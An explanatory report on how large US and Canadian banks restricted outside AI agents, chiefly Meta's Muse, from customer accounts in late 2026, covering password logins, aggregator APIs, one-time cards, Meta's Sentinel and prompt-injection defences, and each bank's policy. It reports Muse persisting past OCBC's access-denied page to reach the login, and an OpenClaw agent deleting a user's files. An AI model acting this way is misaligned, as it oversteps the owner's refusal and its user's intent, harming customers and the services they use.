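# How US and Canadian banks shut outside AI agents out of customer accounts in October 2026

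## What happened, and how does an outside AI agent reach a bank account?

In October 2026 several of the largest banks in the United States and Canada closed their customers' accounts to AI agents run by other companies. The best known of these agents is Muse, which Meta launched in the United States on 8 September. Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents'*, reported that Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said on a 13 October earnings call that the bank would not let outside agents log in to accounts or act in them. Citigroup, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab also said that week that outside agents could not move customers' money, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). The Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) told its staff of a similar ban on 27 October, in a memo described in 凤凰网's *加拿大最大银行对AI下封禁令* (2026), a Chinese report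 that draws on Bloomberg. By 2 November CIBC and TD were also blocking outside agents, according to MobileSyrup's *Canadian banks blocking AI agents amid security concerns* (2026). In early December Koh and Chee (2026), in *OCBC blocks AI agents like Muse from transacting on users’ behalf*, reported that OCBC and Standard Chartered were blocking them in Singapore too. Some smaller US banks are instead giving agents access, as Yang reported in *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts*.

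News reports often fail to distinguish between a stated policy, a contract term and a technical block, but a bank can have any one of these without the others. Dimon's remark to investors was a stated policy. Contract terms bind the customer, and Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, found banks rapidly rewriting theirs. A technical block is software that keeps the agent out. Schwab evidently has one, since PYMNTS reported that it was stopping Muse dozens of times a week. Bank of Montreal (BMO) has a stated policy, but it is unclear whether its systems can enforce it. Its spokesperson said that it does not permit agents on its digital properties, in a statement published in BNN Bloomberg's *Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns* (2026).

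### What makes a program an agent

An AI agent is software built on a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that takes actions instead of only answering questions. A chatbot asked where savings earn more will list accounts, while an agent can go to a bank's website, fill in the application form and come back to the user for approval. Meta's agent, Muse, runs on its own computer in Meta's cloud, with its own browser, and keeps working after the user closes the app, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) described it as more proactive and longer-running than typical chatbots.

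An outside agent is an AI agent that a company other than the bank runs for the bank's customer. Muse is therefore an outside agent at every bank. An assistant that a bank builds into its own app is not an outside agent, and the October restrictions do not apply to it.

Budgeting apps have connected to bank accounts for years without causing similar alarm. An app such as Quicken collects balances and transactions and sorts them into categories, and its programmers decided in advance what data it would request and how it would use it. An agent works out its steps as it goes, based on the customer's instruction and whatever it reads. It can therefore do jobs that nobody programmed, but neither the customer nor the bank can list beforehand everything it might try.

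Suppose a customer has $15,000 in a checking account that pays almost no interest, and asks an agent to move the spare cash to an account with a better rate. The agent has to check the balance, estimate how much the customer needs for upcoming bills, choose a savings account (and probably open it), and transfer the money. How many of these steps it can complete depends on how it gets access to the customer's money.

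### Logging in with the customer's password

The oldest method is credential sharing, in which customers give another person or program their username and password. A Muse user can type the password into the agent's browser. Meta said it keeps these credentials in secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. The agent opens the bank's ordinary website and logs in. If the bank sends a one-time code to the customer's phone, the customer usually has to give it to the agent. The agent then uses the site as a person would, reading each page and choosing which button to click.

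An outside AI agent reaches a bank account partly through an old technique called screen scraping, which means logging in with a customer's credentials and reading data off pages meant for the customer. A budgeting app's scraper only reads those pages, but an agent can also press the transfer button.

The bank receives a valid login followed by clicks. It may pick up signs that a machine is clicking, and a JPMorgan spokesperson told Hong that the bank refuses agents using customers' credentials when it detects them. But detection is patchy. An executive at one bank told Mills that it struggled to distinguish between agents, and to tell whether a customer had authorised an agent or the agent had got in some other way. Mills's sources also described agents contacting bank call centres, where web browser checks don't help.

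Koh and Chee reported that their newspaper, The Straits Times, instructed Muse to access an account at OCBC. The agent first reached a page denying it access. It kept trying without further prompting, eventually reached the login page and asked the user for her credentials. Koh and Chee did not report a completed login, so the test showed that the agent could get past the initial block, but not how OCBC's systems would have treated it inside an account.

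An agent that logs in with a customer's password can do roughly what the customer can. Permission to send money, pay bills or trade is called transactional access, and the password grants all of it because a password can't be limited to viewing balances. The agent's maker sets limits on what the agent does, and the bank plays no part in enforcing them. Meta said that Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions such as a purchase, and that a separate program, the Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet.

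An agent with the customer's password can, in principle, complete the request for a better rate. It reads the balance, looks back over a few months of bills, applies for a savings account elsewhere, adds it as a destination for transfers and sends the money. A block at the login page would stop it, and an identity check at the new bank or a security check on the first transfer might. The customer can also refuse when Muse asks for approval. On 1 October, Crosman (2026) reported in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia were obstacles to Muse or any other agent emptying banks of consumers' deposits soon.

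Withdrawing the agent's permission is awkward. The customer can disconnect the bank in Muse, but the password still works, so the customer has to trust Meta to stop using it. Changing the password at the bank is more reliable, but it also locks out every other program that used the old one. The bank cannot cancel the agent's permission separately because the bank never issued it.

### Reading data through an aggregator or a bank's API

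Banks were trying to get rid of shared passwords before personal agents appeared. For a long time, a budgeting app could reach an account only by using the customer's login to scrape data from the bank's pages. EMARKETER's *Schwab, Fidelity, JPMorgan continue the data access crackdown* traces the banks' objection to data security and liability. The app's maker ends up holding a store of working bank logins, each of which would give a thief the whole account, and a scraper can copy everything on a page whether or not the app needs it.

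An API (application programming interface) is a defined connection through which one program requests data or actions from another. As APIs spread and banks signed agreements with the firms that use them, third parties in many cases no longer needed customers' passwords. Fidelity and then Schwab restricted third parties that logged in with customers' credentials. Besides security, APIs probably appealed to banks because a bank can set terms for a dedicated connection, including a price. JPMorgan introduced fees for access to its customers' data. EMARKETER was sceptical of the security argument, and accepted it as a reason to shut third parties out only where a firm lacked the resources to build them another way in.

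Open banking lets customers give outside firms access to their account data through a dedicated connection, without sharing a password. Most apps reach banks through a data aggregator, a company that connects many banks to many outside apps. Muse uses Plaid, an aggregator that supports connections to more than 12,000 financial institutions and apps in the United States, according to *Plaid powers Meta's new AI agent, Muse* (McGuirk, 2026).

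The customer first chooses a bank inside Muse. Plaid then sets up the connection, typically by sending the customer to the bank's own login page, so that only the bank receives the password. Once the customer agrees to share an account, an access token replaces the password that such connections used to rely on. The token is a revocable digital key that lets a program do only certain things for a certain time. When Muse needs a balance, Plaid requests it from the bank under that permission and passes it on. The data can also include transactions, investment holdings and mortgage details.

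A token can be limited to one person or to certain kinds of data. In Replit's *Plaid connector*, a tool for people who build apps, each user of an app connects their own accounts and gets a separate token. According to *Add financial insights to your agent*, a developer guide from the payments company Stripe, an agent whose maker has not registered can see only a customer's transactions in Link, Stripe's payment wallet. The maker must register before the agent can see balances and transactions from outside bank accounts.

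The request reaches the bank through an interface built for programs, so it doesn't look like a customer at a keyboard. It comes from a company the bank knows, and the bank can match it to one customer's consent.

An agent usually gets read-only access, which lets it see balances and transactions but not move money or change anything. Mills reported that most banks had authorised this for agents or were heading that way. PYMNTS noted that the four institutions that refused in October to let agents move money still let authorised connectors read balances. The technology allows more than this, since an API can carry instructions as easily as data, and a bank can accept some instructions and refuse others. In August 2026 the German bank Scalable Capital opened its investment platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. According to Hong, the assistants could place trades that the user had approved,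 but could not make payments or withdraw money.

On a read-only connection, an agent asked to find a better rate can see the $15,000, estimate from past transactions that the customer will need $6,000 of it over the next few weeks, and suggest an account that would pay more on the remaining $9,000. Its token does not cover transfers, so the customer has to log in and move the money by hand.

Customers can end this arrangement much more easily than one that uses a password. They can disconnect in Plaid Portal, where people manage their Plaid connections, or in Muse's own settings, without changing their bank password or disrupting other apps. Disconnecting stops new data from reaching the agent but does not by itself erase what it has already received. Customers have to do that through Meta, which lets people tell Muse to forget specific things.

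### Paying by card, without entering the account

An agent can also spend a customer's money without any access to the account. In the simplest case, the customer gives it a card number and it types the number into a shop's checkout page. The bank receives only a request to approve a charge of a certain amount at a certain merchant. The Wall Street Journal reported on 13 November that JPMorgan refuses such purchases, while agents already shop with cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup (relayed in PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards*, 2026).

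Sharing a card number carries some of the same risks as sharing a password. The number works at most shops, up to the card's limit, and a customer who regrets sharing it has to block or replace the card.

One-time cards avoid this. Muse pays through Link, and Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* describes the steps. The agent works out how the seller takes payment, then submits a spend request naming the seller and the amount. Once the customer approves, Link returns a one-time payment credential, so the agent never receives the real card or bank number. When Muse launched, Stripe said the agent could check out at the more than one million businesses that accept Link, using a payment method the customer had already saved there. Elsewhere, Muse gets a virtual card limited to the approved purchase. Every request needed the customer's approval when Stripe introduced the wallet, but Stripe's *Giving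 agents the ability to pay* also announced plans to let people set spending limits and choose when an agent may buy without asking.

With a one-time card, the agent enters a card number that the customer's bank didn't issue, which changes what the bank has to judge. PYMNTS reported that agents' purchases go through on Stripe's card. Merchants are less happy with it because it counts as a commercial card, which costs them more to accept.

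The customer has little to revoke afterwards because the card can't be used again once the purchase is complete. Link also lets customers see what an agent has bought and manage which agents are connected.

A card is close to useless, though, for the customer with $15,000 in checking. It doesn't show the agent the account balance, so the agent can't tell how much of the money is spare. Cards are made for paying merchants, and the agent normally can't use one to move money into savings. A credit card wouldn't even draw on the $15,000, because it spends borrowed money.

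## What is Meta's Muse, and what can it do with money?

Muse can log in with a password, read balances through Plaid and pay by card. Meta said in its launch announcement that anyone could use it without technical experience, and gave examples of tasks such as booking travel, lowering a bill and selling a car for more. The announcement doesn't mention banks, but Meta clearly expects Muse to deal with people's money. In an August essay, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised everyone an agent that would work around the clock on their health, careers and finances (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). SiliconANGLE also listed financial apps among those Muse must connect to for its work.

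### Who can use it, and what it runs on

At launch, Muse was open to people aged 18 and over in the United States. They can use it in an iPhone or Android app, on the web or through WhatsApp. Meta said support for its AI glasses would follow. Muse has a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the free tier should be enough for the vast majority of users. Muse carries no advertising, but Wang said Meta was exploring "commerce opportunities" that could bring in more revenue. Meta may therefore eventually earn money from what people buy through Muse.

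It is less clear when people outside the United States could start using Muse. Global News' *AI agents banned by several of Canada’s biggest banks as fears grow* gives Muse as an example of the agents that Canadian banks were banning, but the banks may have banned it before their customers could get it. By early December, The Straits Times was testing Muse on a bank in Singapore, so either Meta had widened access by then or the US limit was easy to get around.

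At launch, Muse ran on Muse Spark 1.3, a language model Meta had released six days earlier. Wang called the model "very competitive with frontier models", according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). According to Sheasha's *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026), Meta concentrated in training on skills including using software tools without first seeing examples, following instructions through long tasks and staying alert to prompt injection, which is text planted in a web page, email or file that an AI agent mistakes for instructions.

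Sheasha, a vice president at Meta, wrote that staff had been using Muse since early 2026. They gave it access to their inboxes and calendars and let it run unattended, which "didn't always work out as planned".

In October Meta described two newer models for agents, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. They can try other approaches when a task gets difficult, and Meta designed them to check with users before important actions, according to *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026). Meta acknowledged that they make errors in multi-step reasoning and recommended that a person confirm anything irreversible. That advice suits banking, where moving money takes several steps and can be hard to undo.

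Faisal (2026), in *OCBC Blocks Meta's Muse and Other AI Agents From Its Banking Platform*, reports that when The Straits Times tested Muse at OCBC, the agent kept trying after the bank refused it entry, but never got past the login page. Such persistence is useful when a website is slow or a form is broken, but less welcome when the website's owner has refused the agent entry.

### The virtual machine and the Sentinel

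Each user's Muse runs on a separate virtual machine, a computer simulated on Meta's hardware. This keeps the agent away from other users' data. Users can watch the browser as Muse uses it.

Muse reaches other services from this machine through connectors, which use a service's API, or through the browser. Meta built some connectors with the service providers, and Muse can write its own for services that have an API. It can use the browser for everything else, so it can open a bank's login page even if the bank has no agreement with Meta.

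Sheasha wrote that Meta designed the system assuming that attackers might target the agent through the data it reads. Engineers therefore split each virtual machine in two. Muse works in one part, called the runtime cell, with the user's files and the tools it runs. The stored passwords are outside the cell, as are the programs that check the language model's input and output for prompt injection and other threats. A malicious web page that took control of Muse would not thereby control any of these, because even full administrator rights inside the cell don't give control over the rest of the machine.

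The Sentinel is itself an agent, and Meta also keeps it separate from Muse. When Muse proposes an action, such as sending an email, the Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the user. Users can let Muse read from a service without letting it change anything there. Axios reported that they can also limit a permission to one task, one transaction or a period of time.

eesel's *What is Meta Muse?* (2026), an explainer from a company that sells AI agents to businesses, describes two further rules. If a request has touched the user's private data, the Sentinel won't approve it automatically and asks the user instead. The question appears in the app but outside the chat with Muse, and the answer goes straight to the Sentinel. This matters because a hijacked agent might otherwise claim in the conversation that the user had already agreed.

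Meta's announcement did not list bank transfers among the actions that need the user's approval, though a transfer is at least as sensitive as a purchase. Suppose the customer with $15,000 in checking gives Muse the bank password and asks it to move $9,000 into savings. Muse logs in, fills in the transfer form and tries to submit it. Because the form contains the customer's account details, the rule that eesel describes should make the Sentinel stop the request and ask the customer to approve it before it goes to the bank.

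Whether this works at a particular bank probably depends on how well the Sentinel can interpret the bank's website. With a connector, Meta knows which command reads an email and which one sends it. On a website without one, the Sentinel has to infer from web traffic whether a click will open a statement or move money.

Meta executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start approving without thinking. Muse therefore goes ahead with lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised, and asks only about sensitive ones.

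Meta says each person stays in control of their Muse. Rick Wurster, the chief executive of Schwab, disagrees. He told Bloomberg that neither banks nor customers can control outside agents, according to 金融界's *划清界限* (2026), a Chinese report. His claim is more convincing for banks than for customers. A Muse user can set permissions, refuse a request, disconnect a service and read a full record of what the agent has done and plans to do, but the bank can do none of this. If Muse logs in with a password, the bank cannot tell whether the Sentinel asked the customer before a transfer.

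Sheasha wrote that Muse "can and will still make mistakes", and Meta acknowledges that prompt injection remains unsolved, according to The Rundown AI's *Meta introduces Muse as personal AI agents face growing competition*. At launch Meta opened a programme that pays outsiders up to $300,000 for reporting security flaws, including up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects a single user.

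### How Muse handles passwords

eesel reported that Muse can use a stored password without having access to it, because Muse handles only a surrogate token that stands in for the password. If a web page tricks Muse into revealing all the data it can access, the page should get the useless token instead of the password.

This protects the password from theft but does not limit what Muse can do after logging in. Meta's design gives banks some reassurance about stolen logins, but they have to rely on the Sentinel and the customer's attention to prevent mistaken transfers.

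Meta also said that Muse would soon support 1Password, a password manager, so that the agent could use logins people already have. A customer who keeps a bank password in 1Password might then be able to share it with Muse without typing it.

Customers who share a password also have to trust Meta. The company says it does not pass people's conversations or the data on their virtual machines to its advertising systems. It can still access data when necessary to run, secure or support the service, The Rundown AI reported, and it can train its models on sanitised records of people's interactions unless they opt out. Meta planned to release a version called Muse Confidential VM before the end of 2026. It would encrypt the whole virtual machine with a key only the user holds, so Meta could not read its contents.

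### How Muse pays

Muse's own payment tools are for shopping. The one-time cards it gets through Link expire quickly, according to eesel, so a thief who obtained a card number through prompt injection could do very little with it. Meta also promised support for Shop Pay, Shopify's checkout service.

Meta said Muse was the first AI agent covered by Link's purchase protections. These provide free cover for lost or damaged items and price drops, free returns, and a return guarantee on eligible purchases. If Muse bought the wrong pair of shoes, the user could send them back, but the protections would not help if Muse sent $9,000 to the wrong account, because a bank transfer is not a purchase.

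A mistake with a one-time card can cost the user no more than the purchase they approved, while the loss with a bank password could be as large as the account balance or the bank's transfer limit allows. Meta has therefore put its tightest limits on shopping and relies on more general safeguards for the bank transfers that banks worry about.

### Early use and rival agents

Ortutay ended a launch report for the Associated Press by asking whether people would use Muse. Early reactions were mixed. A thread about the launch on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, drew 379 comments, and eesel summarized the main response as wanting an agent like this, but not from Meta. One user there had asked Muse to sort out a problem with an airline booking, and it found emails confirming that the airline had refunded the food costs. But programmers on a forum are a poor guide to what the general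 public thinks.

Schwab's count of blocked attempts gives a rough idea of how often people were sending Muse into financial accounts. Dozens a week is very few for a firm of Schwab's size. The true number of users was probably higher, because the count leaves out customers who connected through Plaid and any visits Schwab failed to detect.

Muse has many competitors. eesel compared it with OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Google's efforts to build web-browsing agents. Wurster said Schwab was intercepting several kinds of agent each week, so the broker's restrictions apply to more than Muse.

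Rival agents may lack Muse's safeguards. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers. Summer Yue, who works at Meta, gave an OpenClaw agent access to her email, and it deleted files from her Mac, according to Axios. A bank that let in every outside agent would admit some that run without a separate machine or anything like the Sentinel. To admit only agents that meet a certain standard, it would need a reliable way to tell which agent was logging in.

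Companies outside banking have also objected to agents. In September, weeks before Dimon's remarks, Amazon accused Muse of breaking its site's rules, 金融界 reported. Delta Air Lines no longer lets customers book flights through agents, and Yelp, which publishes reviews of local businesses, gives access only to agent companies that pay. The restaurant booking service Resy has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. None of these companies holds customers' savings, so the risk of an emptied account cannot explain their restrictions. Yelp's terms suggest that some companies object more to giving agents free access than to the agents themselves.

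## What did each US institution block, and what did it leave open?

The main US restrictions became public over six weeks, from JPMorgan's earnings call on 13 October to a change in Wells Fargo's online terms on 24 November. Most institutions objected to agents that log in with a customer's password. They differed on trading and card payments, and some disclosed much more than others about their restrictions.

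### JPMorgan Chase, 13 October

Dimon told investors that JPMorgan would not let in "just any outside agent", because that was too risky for customers and the bank. His wording suggests that he was not ruling out every agent for good. The ban covers moving money and paying bills, according to PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026). JPMorgan said that rogue agents could number in the thousands and that it would block outside agents until it finished building its own tools to protect customers, according to Albu's *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (2026).

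JPMorgan also has a technical block, but it is narrower than the policy. On the same call, the chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum, said the bank blocks some of the credential-sharing services that let agents move money, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Barnum called this method of access insecure. The spokesperson who told Hong that JPMorgan turns away agents using customers' credentials limited the claim to agents the bank detects. An agent that logs in undetected therefore breaks the bank's policy without being blocked.

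A JPMorgan spokeswoman told CNBC that the bank currently blocks outside agents from acting for retail customers (Cohen, 2026, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*). Her statement did not cover the companies and large investors that JPMorgan also serves.

Chase did not block open banking. Its spokesperson told Hong that the bank supports data sharing that customers have authorised through open banking providers, so a customer should still be able to share a balance with Muse through Plaid. Meta declined to tell Hong whether Muse could still help people with their finances if more banks tightened their restrictions.

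A Chase spokesperson told Mills that customers should not give anyone their usernames and passwords. That advice applies to people as well as agents and is not in itself a contract term. Mills also reported that most banks' guidelines already require customers to log in themselves. On the earnings call, JPMorgan's executives warned that customers could be liable for unwanted actions by an agent using their credentials.

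JPMorgan's position on cards has changed since October. By 13 November it was refusing purchases in which an agent used a card number that the customer had given the agent. On 7 December The Information reported that the bank was in talks with leading technology firms to build its cards into their agents, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Talks With LLMs to Embed Cards in AI Agents* (2026). The talks are consistent with the block, which applies to agents that pay with a card number JPMorgan never agreed to share with them.

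### Bank of America, 14 October

Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, explained the bank's position in a CNBC interview a day after Dimon's remarks. The bank was limiting agents' access to consumer deposits while it worked out who is liable for a payment an AI system authorises, Albu reported. It wanted a person to approve any money leaving an account. It was also working with agent providers so that customers would not lose track of money an agent had moved.

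Requiring a person's approval is less strict than banning agents from transfers, because an agent could still fill in the payee and amount for the customer to confirm. Muse's Sentinel may already ask for this confirmation, but Bank of America can't check whether it did. The bank would probably want customers to approve transfers where it can see them do so, or at least want reliable proof that they had.

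It is less clear how Bank of America enforces its restriction. PYMNTS reported that four institutions, including Bank of America, now turn away customers who hand their login to an agent, which would require a technical block. But the remarks that Albu relayed describe only a policy, and "limiting" access could mean several things.

Agents can still read balances through authorised connectors and shop with the bank's cards. Allowing credit card purchases doesn't conflict with Moynihan's position on deposits, because they don't take money out of a deposit account. But an agent forbidden to send $200 from a customer's checking account might be able to spend $200 on the same customer's credit card.

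### Charles Schwab, 15 October

Wurster, Schwab's chief executive, said on a 15 October earnings call that the broker was blocking unauthorised agents that tried to log in for clients. Cohen reported that on 28 October, at Schwab's conference for financial advisers in Boston, Wurster said, "we block that activity using technology". Schwab has confirmed a technical block on the record more plainly than any of the banks.

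Wurster said that a particular agent might try to log in 30, 40 or 50 times a week, so the total across all agents is presumably higher. Wurster took the low numbers as a sign that few clients want to hand over their credentials. That may be right, but the block could also be keeping the numbers down, since clients who know that Schwab turns agents away have little reason to send one.

Schwab left more open than the large banks. Wurster said on the October call that clients could connect language models to Schwab as long as Schwab controlled the sign-in, but that the models could not move money. A growing number of clients were already trading through language models and APIs. Schwab was also testing a connection for traders that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI models to outside data and tools. The test began with a single AI model, according to EconoTimes'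 *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026).

Schwab therefore distinguishes between trading and moving money. If a client's AI model buys shares with cash in the account, the shares stay at Schwab. A transfer sends the cash elsewhere, and Schwab may be unable to recover it. A bad trade can still lose a client a lot of money, so the restriction protects clients against theft and misdirected payments more than against an agent's poor judgement.

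Many independent financial advisers keep their clients' investments at Schwab and can connect to it through Claude for Financial Advisors, a product from the AI company Anthropic. Schwab has limited that connection to read-only access, Cohen reported.

### Citigroup, by 19 October

Citi said it does not allow outside agents or assistants to log in to customers' accounts or carry out transactions directly within its digital banking platforms. Albu reported the statement on 19 October in an article that drew partly on the Financial Times. Citi described the ban as a policy to protect customers' accounts and information.

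Citi's statement is more precise than Dimon's or Moynihan's. It rules out logging in as well as making transactions, so an agent may not use the customer's password even to read a balance. It covers only Citi's own platforms, and an agent paying at a shop's checkout never enters Citi's website or app, which may explain why agents could shop with Citi cards in November.

Citi customers can still give certain open banking providers limited, read-only access to their account information. Citi decides which providers qualify, so some less common apps may be excluded.

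Citi's statement gives the bank's policy but doesn't describe how it would stop an agent. Citi may well have a technical block, since PYMNTS counted it among the four institutions that turn agents away at login.

### Morgan Stanley, 22 October

The evidence on Morgan Stanley is weaker. Mills, citing unnamed people familiar with the decision, reported on 22 October that the bank had begun blocking outside agents from its platforms. Its spokesperson said only that the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms".

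The two accounts can both be true. Morgan Stanley could have blocked agents as a precaution before any got in. Its spokesperson may also have meant something narrower by "rogue" than Mills's sources did. Mills was mostly describing agents that customers had let in with their own passwords, and a bank might not call those rogue even if it wanted them out. The spokesperson's remark neither confirmed nor denied the block, so the block seems likely but is unconfirmed. The article did not specify whether clients could still share data with an agent through an aggregator.

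### Wells Fargo, 24 November

Mills named Wells Fargo among the banks rushing to contain the risks from agents, but did not report any specific step it had taken. Four days later, the financial technology newsletter *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026) listed six institutions that had restricted outside agents since mid-October: Wells Fargo, JPMorgan, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Schwab.

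The better-documented change at Wells Fargo is to its contract terms. Beliūnas reported in October that the bank would treat an agent's actions as the customer's own from 24 November. The bank updated its online terms on that date and told customers they were responsible for what their agents do with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026).

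JPMorgan and Citi told customers that agents may not access their accounts, while Wells Fargo's new term covers what happens after an agent gets access. A bank that could reliably block every agent would have little need for such a term. If an agent misread an instruction and sent $9,000 to the wrong person, Wells Fargo could argue that the customer had in effect made the transfer. The term alone doesn't settle who would bear the loss, because federal rules on electronic transfers also apply.

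### Viewing but not moving money

The table sets out the position at each institution, and adds the broker Robinhood, which took a different course.

| Institution | Date (2026) | Log-in with password | Read-only access through an API | Moving money | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 13 October | No, when the bank detects it | Yes, through open banking providers | No | Dimon, Barnum and a spokesperson, in Hong and EconoTimes |
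| Bank of America | 14 October | No, according to press reports | Yes, through authorised connectors | Only with a person's approval, once liability is settled | CNBC interview, in Albu; PYMNTS |
| Charles Schwab | 15 October | No; software blocks it | Yes, if Schwab controls the sign-in | No, but some clients trade through AI models | Wurster, in Cohen |
| Citigroup | By 19 October | No | Yes, through certain open banking providers | No, on Citi's own platforms | Citi's statement, in Albu |
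| Morgan Stanley | 22 October | No, according to unnamed sources | Unclear | Unclear | Mills |
| Wells Fargo | 24 November | Unclear; one newsletter lists it as restricting agents | Unclear | Unclear; customers are responsible for what their agents do | PYMNTS; Beliūnas |
| Robinhood | May | Unclear | Yes | Share trades and card purchases, without approval of each one | Robinhood's announcement, in Cohen |

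JPMorgan, Bank of America, Schwab and Citi generally let agents that connect through an API view money but not move it. They don't want agents to use a customer's password to enter an account, even to look at a balance. News reports often leave out this second part, which is misleading.

The four institutions therefore have two separate objections between them, one to agents using customers' passwords and one to agents moving money. Meta could meet the first by having Muse connect to bank accounts only through Plaid, but Muse still couldn't make a transfer at Citi. Schwab wouldn't let Muse log in with a client's password even if Meta promised that Muse would never make transfers.

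The banks probably found it easy to agree on read-only access because they already gave it to budgeting apps. A bank that also allowed transfers would have to decide what proof of the customer's approval it needed and who would pay for mistakes. In October, Bank of America was still working out who would pay.

Under this rule, the customer with $15,000 in checking would still have to make the transfer by hand at JPMorgan, Bank of America or Citi. At Schwab, a client who trades through an AI model could in principle have it move spare cash into a higher-yielding fund, but not to another bank.

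### Exceptions and other courses

Cards are the most common exception. Agents can still use cards from Bank of America and Citi, as well as from Capital One, a large card issuer that Beliūnas did not list as restricting agents. If JPMorgan's talks with technology firms succeed, it could end up with a more formal arrangement for card payments than these rivals have.

Robinhood allows much more. In May, four months before Muse launched, it announced that investors could connect outside agents to their accounts. Cohen reported that the agents could trade shares and make credit card purchases without the customer approving each transaction. Robinhood customers can give permission in advance, while Bank of America wants a person to approve money as it leaves. Some smaller US banks have also chosen to give agents access, so the restrictions at the largest banks are not an industry-wide ban.

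The largest banks do not seem to regard their restrictions as permanent either. JPMorgan and Bank of America both tied theirs to unfinished work, and Schwab planned to open its trial to more clients and AI models in the coming months. Several industry and bank executives told Mills that they needed to find a middle ground because customers would want to use agents. In September Beliūnas predicted that big banks would block unidentified agents, build their own and later sell access to outsiders. By 26 October the newsletter reported that they had done the first two and were negotiating the third.

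## What did Canada's banks do?

Canada's largest banks restricted outside agents about two weeks after JPMorgan did. RBC, the biggest, announced its decision on 27 October, and BMO, CIBC and TD had made the same decision by early November. Like the US banks, they objected to agents accessing accounts directly. But Canadian customers have fewer safe alternatives, because Canada has not finished writing its open banking rules.

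### RBC's decision

In the week before the announcement, RBC's chief executive, Dave McKay, told Bloomberg Television that the bank was considering blocking Muse from customers' information. In an interview reported on 22 October, Bruce Ross, RBC's head of AI, told The Logic, a Canadian business publication, that RBC would not let agents like Muse into its systems without sufficient safeguards (Chouiekh, 2026, *RBC's AI chief sounds the alarm over AI agents*). He said the bank also needed to be sure it could prevent unauthorised activity by agents, and to establish who was responsible when something went wrong. An RBC spokesperson would not tell Chouiekh what a ban might look like or how the bank could enforce one.

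Five days later, Naim Kazmi, who runs RBC's technology and operations, and Erica Nielsen, who runs its personal banking, told all staff in a memo that the bank was blocking outside agents. According to 凤凰网, they wrote that RBC had first carried out a full security review of the technology and its capabilities. They considered the risk to clients unacceptable, citing both legal liability and the possibility that an agent would do things its user did not expect. An example of the second problem would be an agent moving $9,000 without permission when a client had only asked where savings earn more. It is unclear whether they meant the bank's liability or the client's.

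The ban applies to direct access to what RBC calls its authenticated digital properties, meaning the sites and apps that clients use after signing in. Agents can still read the mortgage rates on RBC's public website, but the ban makes no exception for agents that only check a client's balance. Like Citi's ban, it doesn't obviously cover card payments at a shop's checkout.

RBC told customers the same day in an online article citing fraud and harm to consumers, according to PYMNTS's *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks* (2026). That evening McKay wrote on LinkedIn that for AI to spread through the wider economy, "trust will matter as much as capability".

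RBC spokesperson Jeff Lanthier conceded that the ban might disappoint the small portion of clients who use these tools, BNN Bloomberg reported. RBC may be right that few clients had tried an agent by October, but early use in Canada is a poor guide to eventual demand because Muse had launched only seven weeks earlier, and only in the United States.

Ross objected to agents without sufficient safeguards, which suggests that RBC might negotiate over access to accounts, although 凤凰网 interpreted the decision as a sign that it would not. RBC is not wary of AI in general. Ross told Chouiekh that the bank was confident its own use of AI would generate between $700 million and $1 billion in value by its 2027 financial year.

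RBC stated its policy in the memo and the customer notice, and describes it as a block. It has said less than Schwab about whether it has software that can recognise and block agents.

### The other large banks

On 28 October, BMO spokesperson John Fenton said that, to protect clients, the bank did not permit agents to access its digital properties or carry out transactions. As worded, this full ban is broader than RBC's because it is not limited to signed-in pages, but BMO probably did not mean to stop agents from reading its public website.

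CIBC and TD took longer to respond. The Canadian Press, which reported Fenton's statement, had heard from neither bank that afternoon. By the next morning, *BMO, CIBC, RBC, TD Bank block personal AI agents* (Lagerquist, 2026) named both among the banks that blocked agents. TD published an announcement on 4 November, according to *The promise and perils of using AI agents for banking* (Forster, 2026).

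The timing may explain why Global News reported on 28 October that some large banks had banned agents while others were only taking first steps to limit them. CIBC and TD may have been in the second group for a day or so. The banks' positions were more uniform two weeks later, when Strickland (2026) reported in *Canada's Big Banks to Block AI from Accessing Personal Bank Accounts* that RBC, TD, CIBC and BMO all considered direct access by agents a serious risk to clients' assets and data.

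Strickland and Lagerquist both wrote that the banks "will block" agents, which is a commitment and doesn't show that any of the four had a working technical block at the time.

The other two Big Six banks, Scotiabank and National Bank, had not answered The Canadian Press by 28 October and were not among the four banks that Strickland named on 12 November. They may still prohibit agents, since a bank's existing terms may already forbid customers to share a password. The positions of Desjardins, the large Quebec cooperative, and of credit unions and online banks are also unclear.

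### Can an agent still see a balance?

JPMorgan, Bank of America, Citi and Schwab all said that customers could still share data with an agent through an authorised connection. The Canadian banks were less explicit. RBC's ban covers only direct access, so it seems to allow an agent that gets its data through an aggregator without signing in to the bank's website. RBC and TD already have connections of this kind for other apps.

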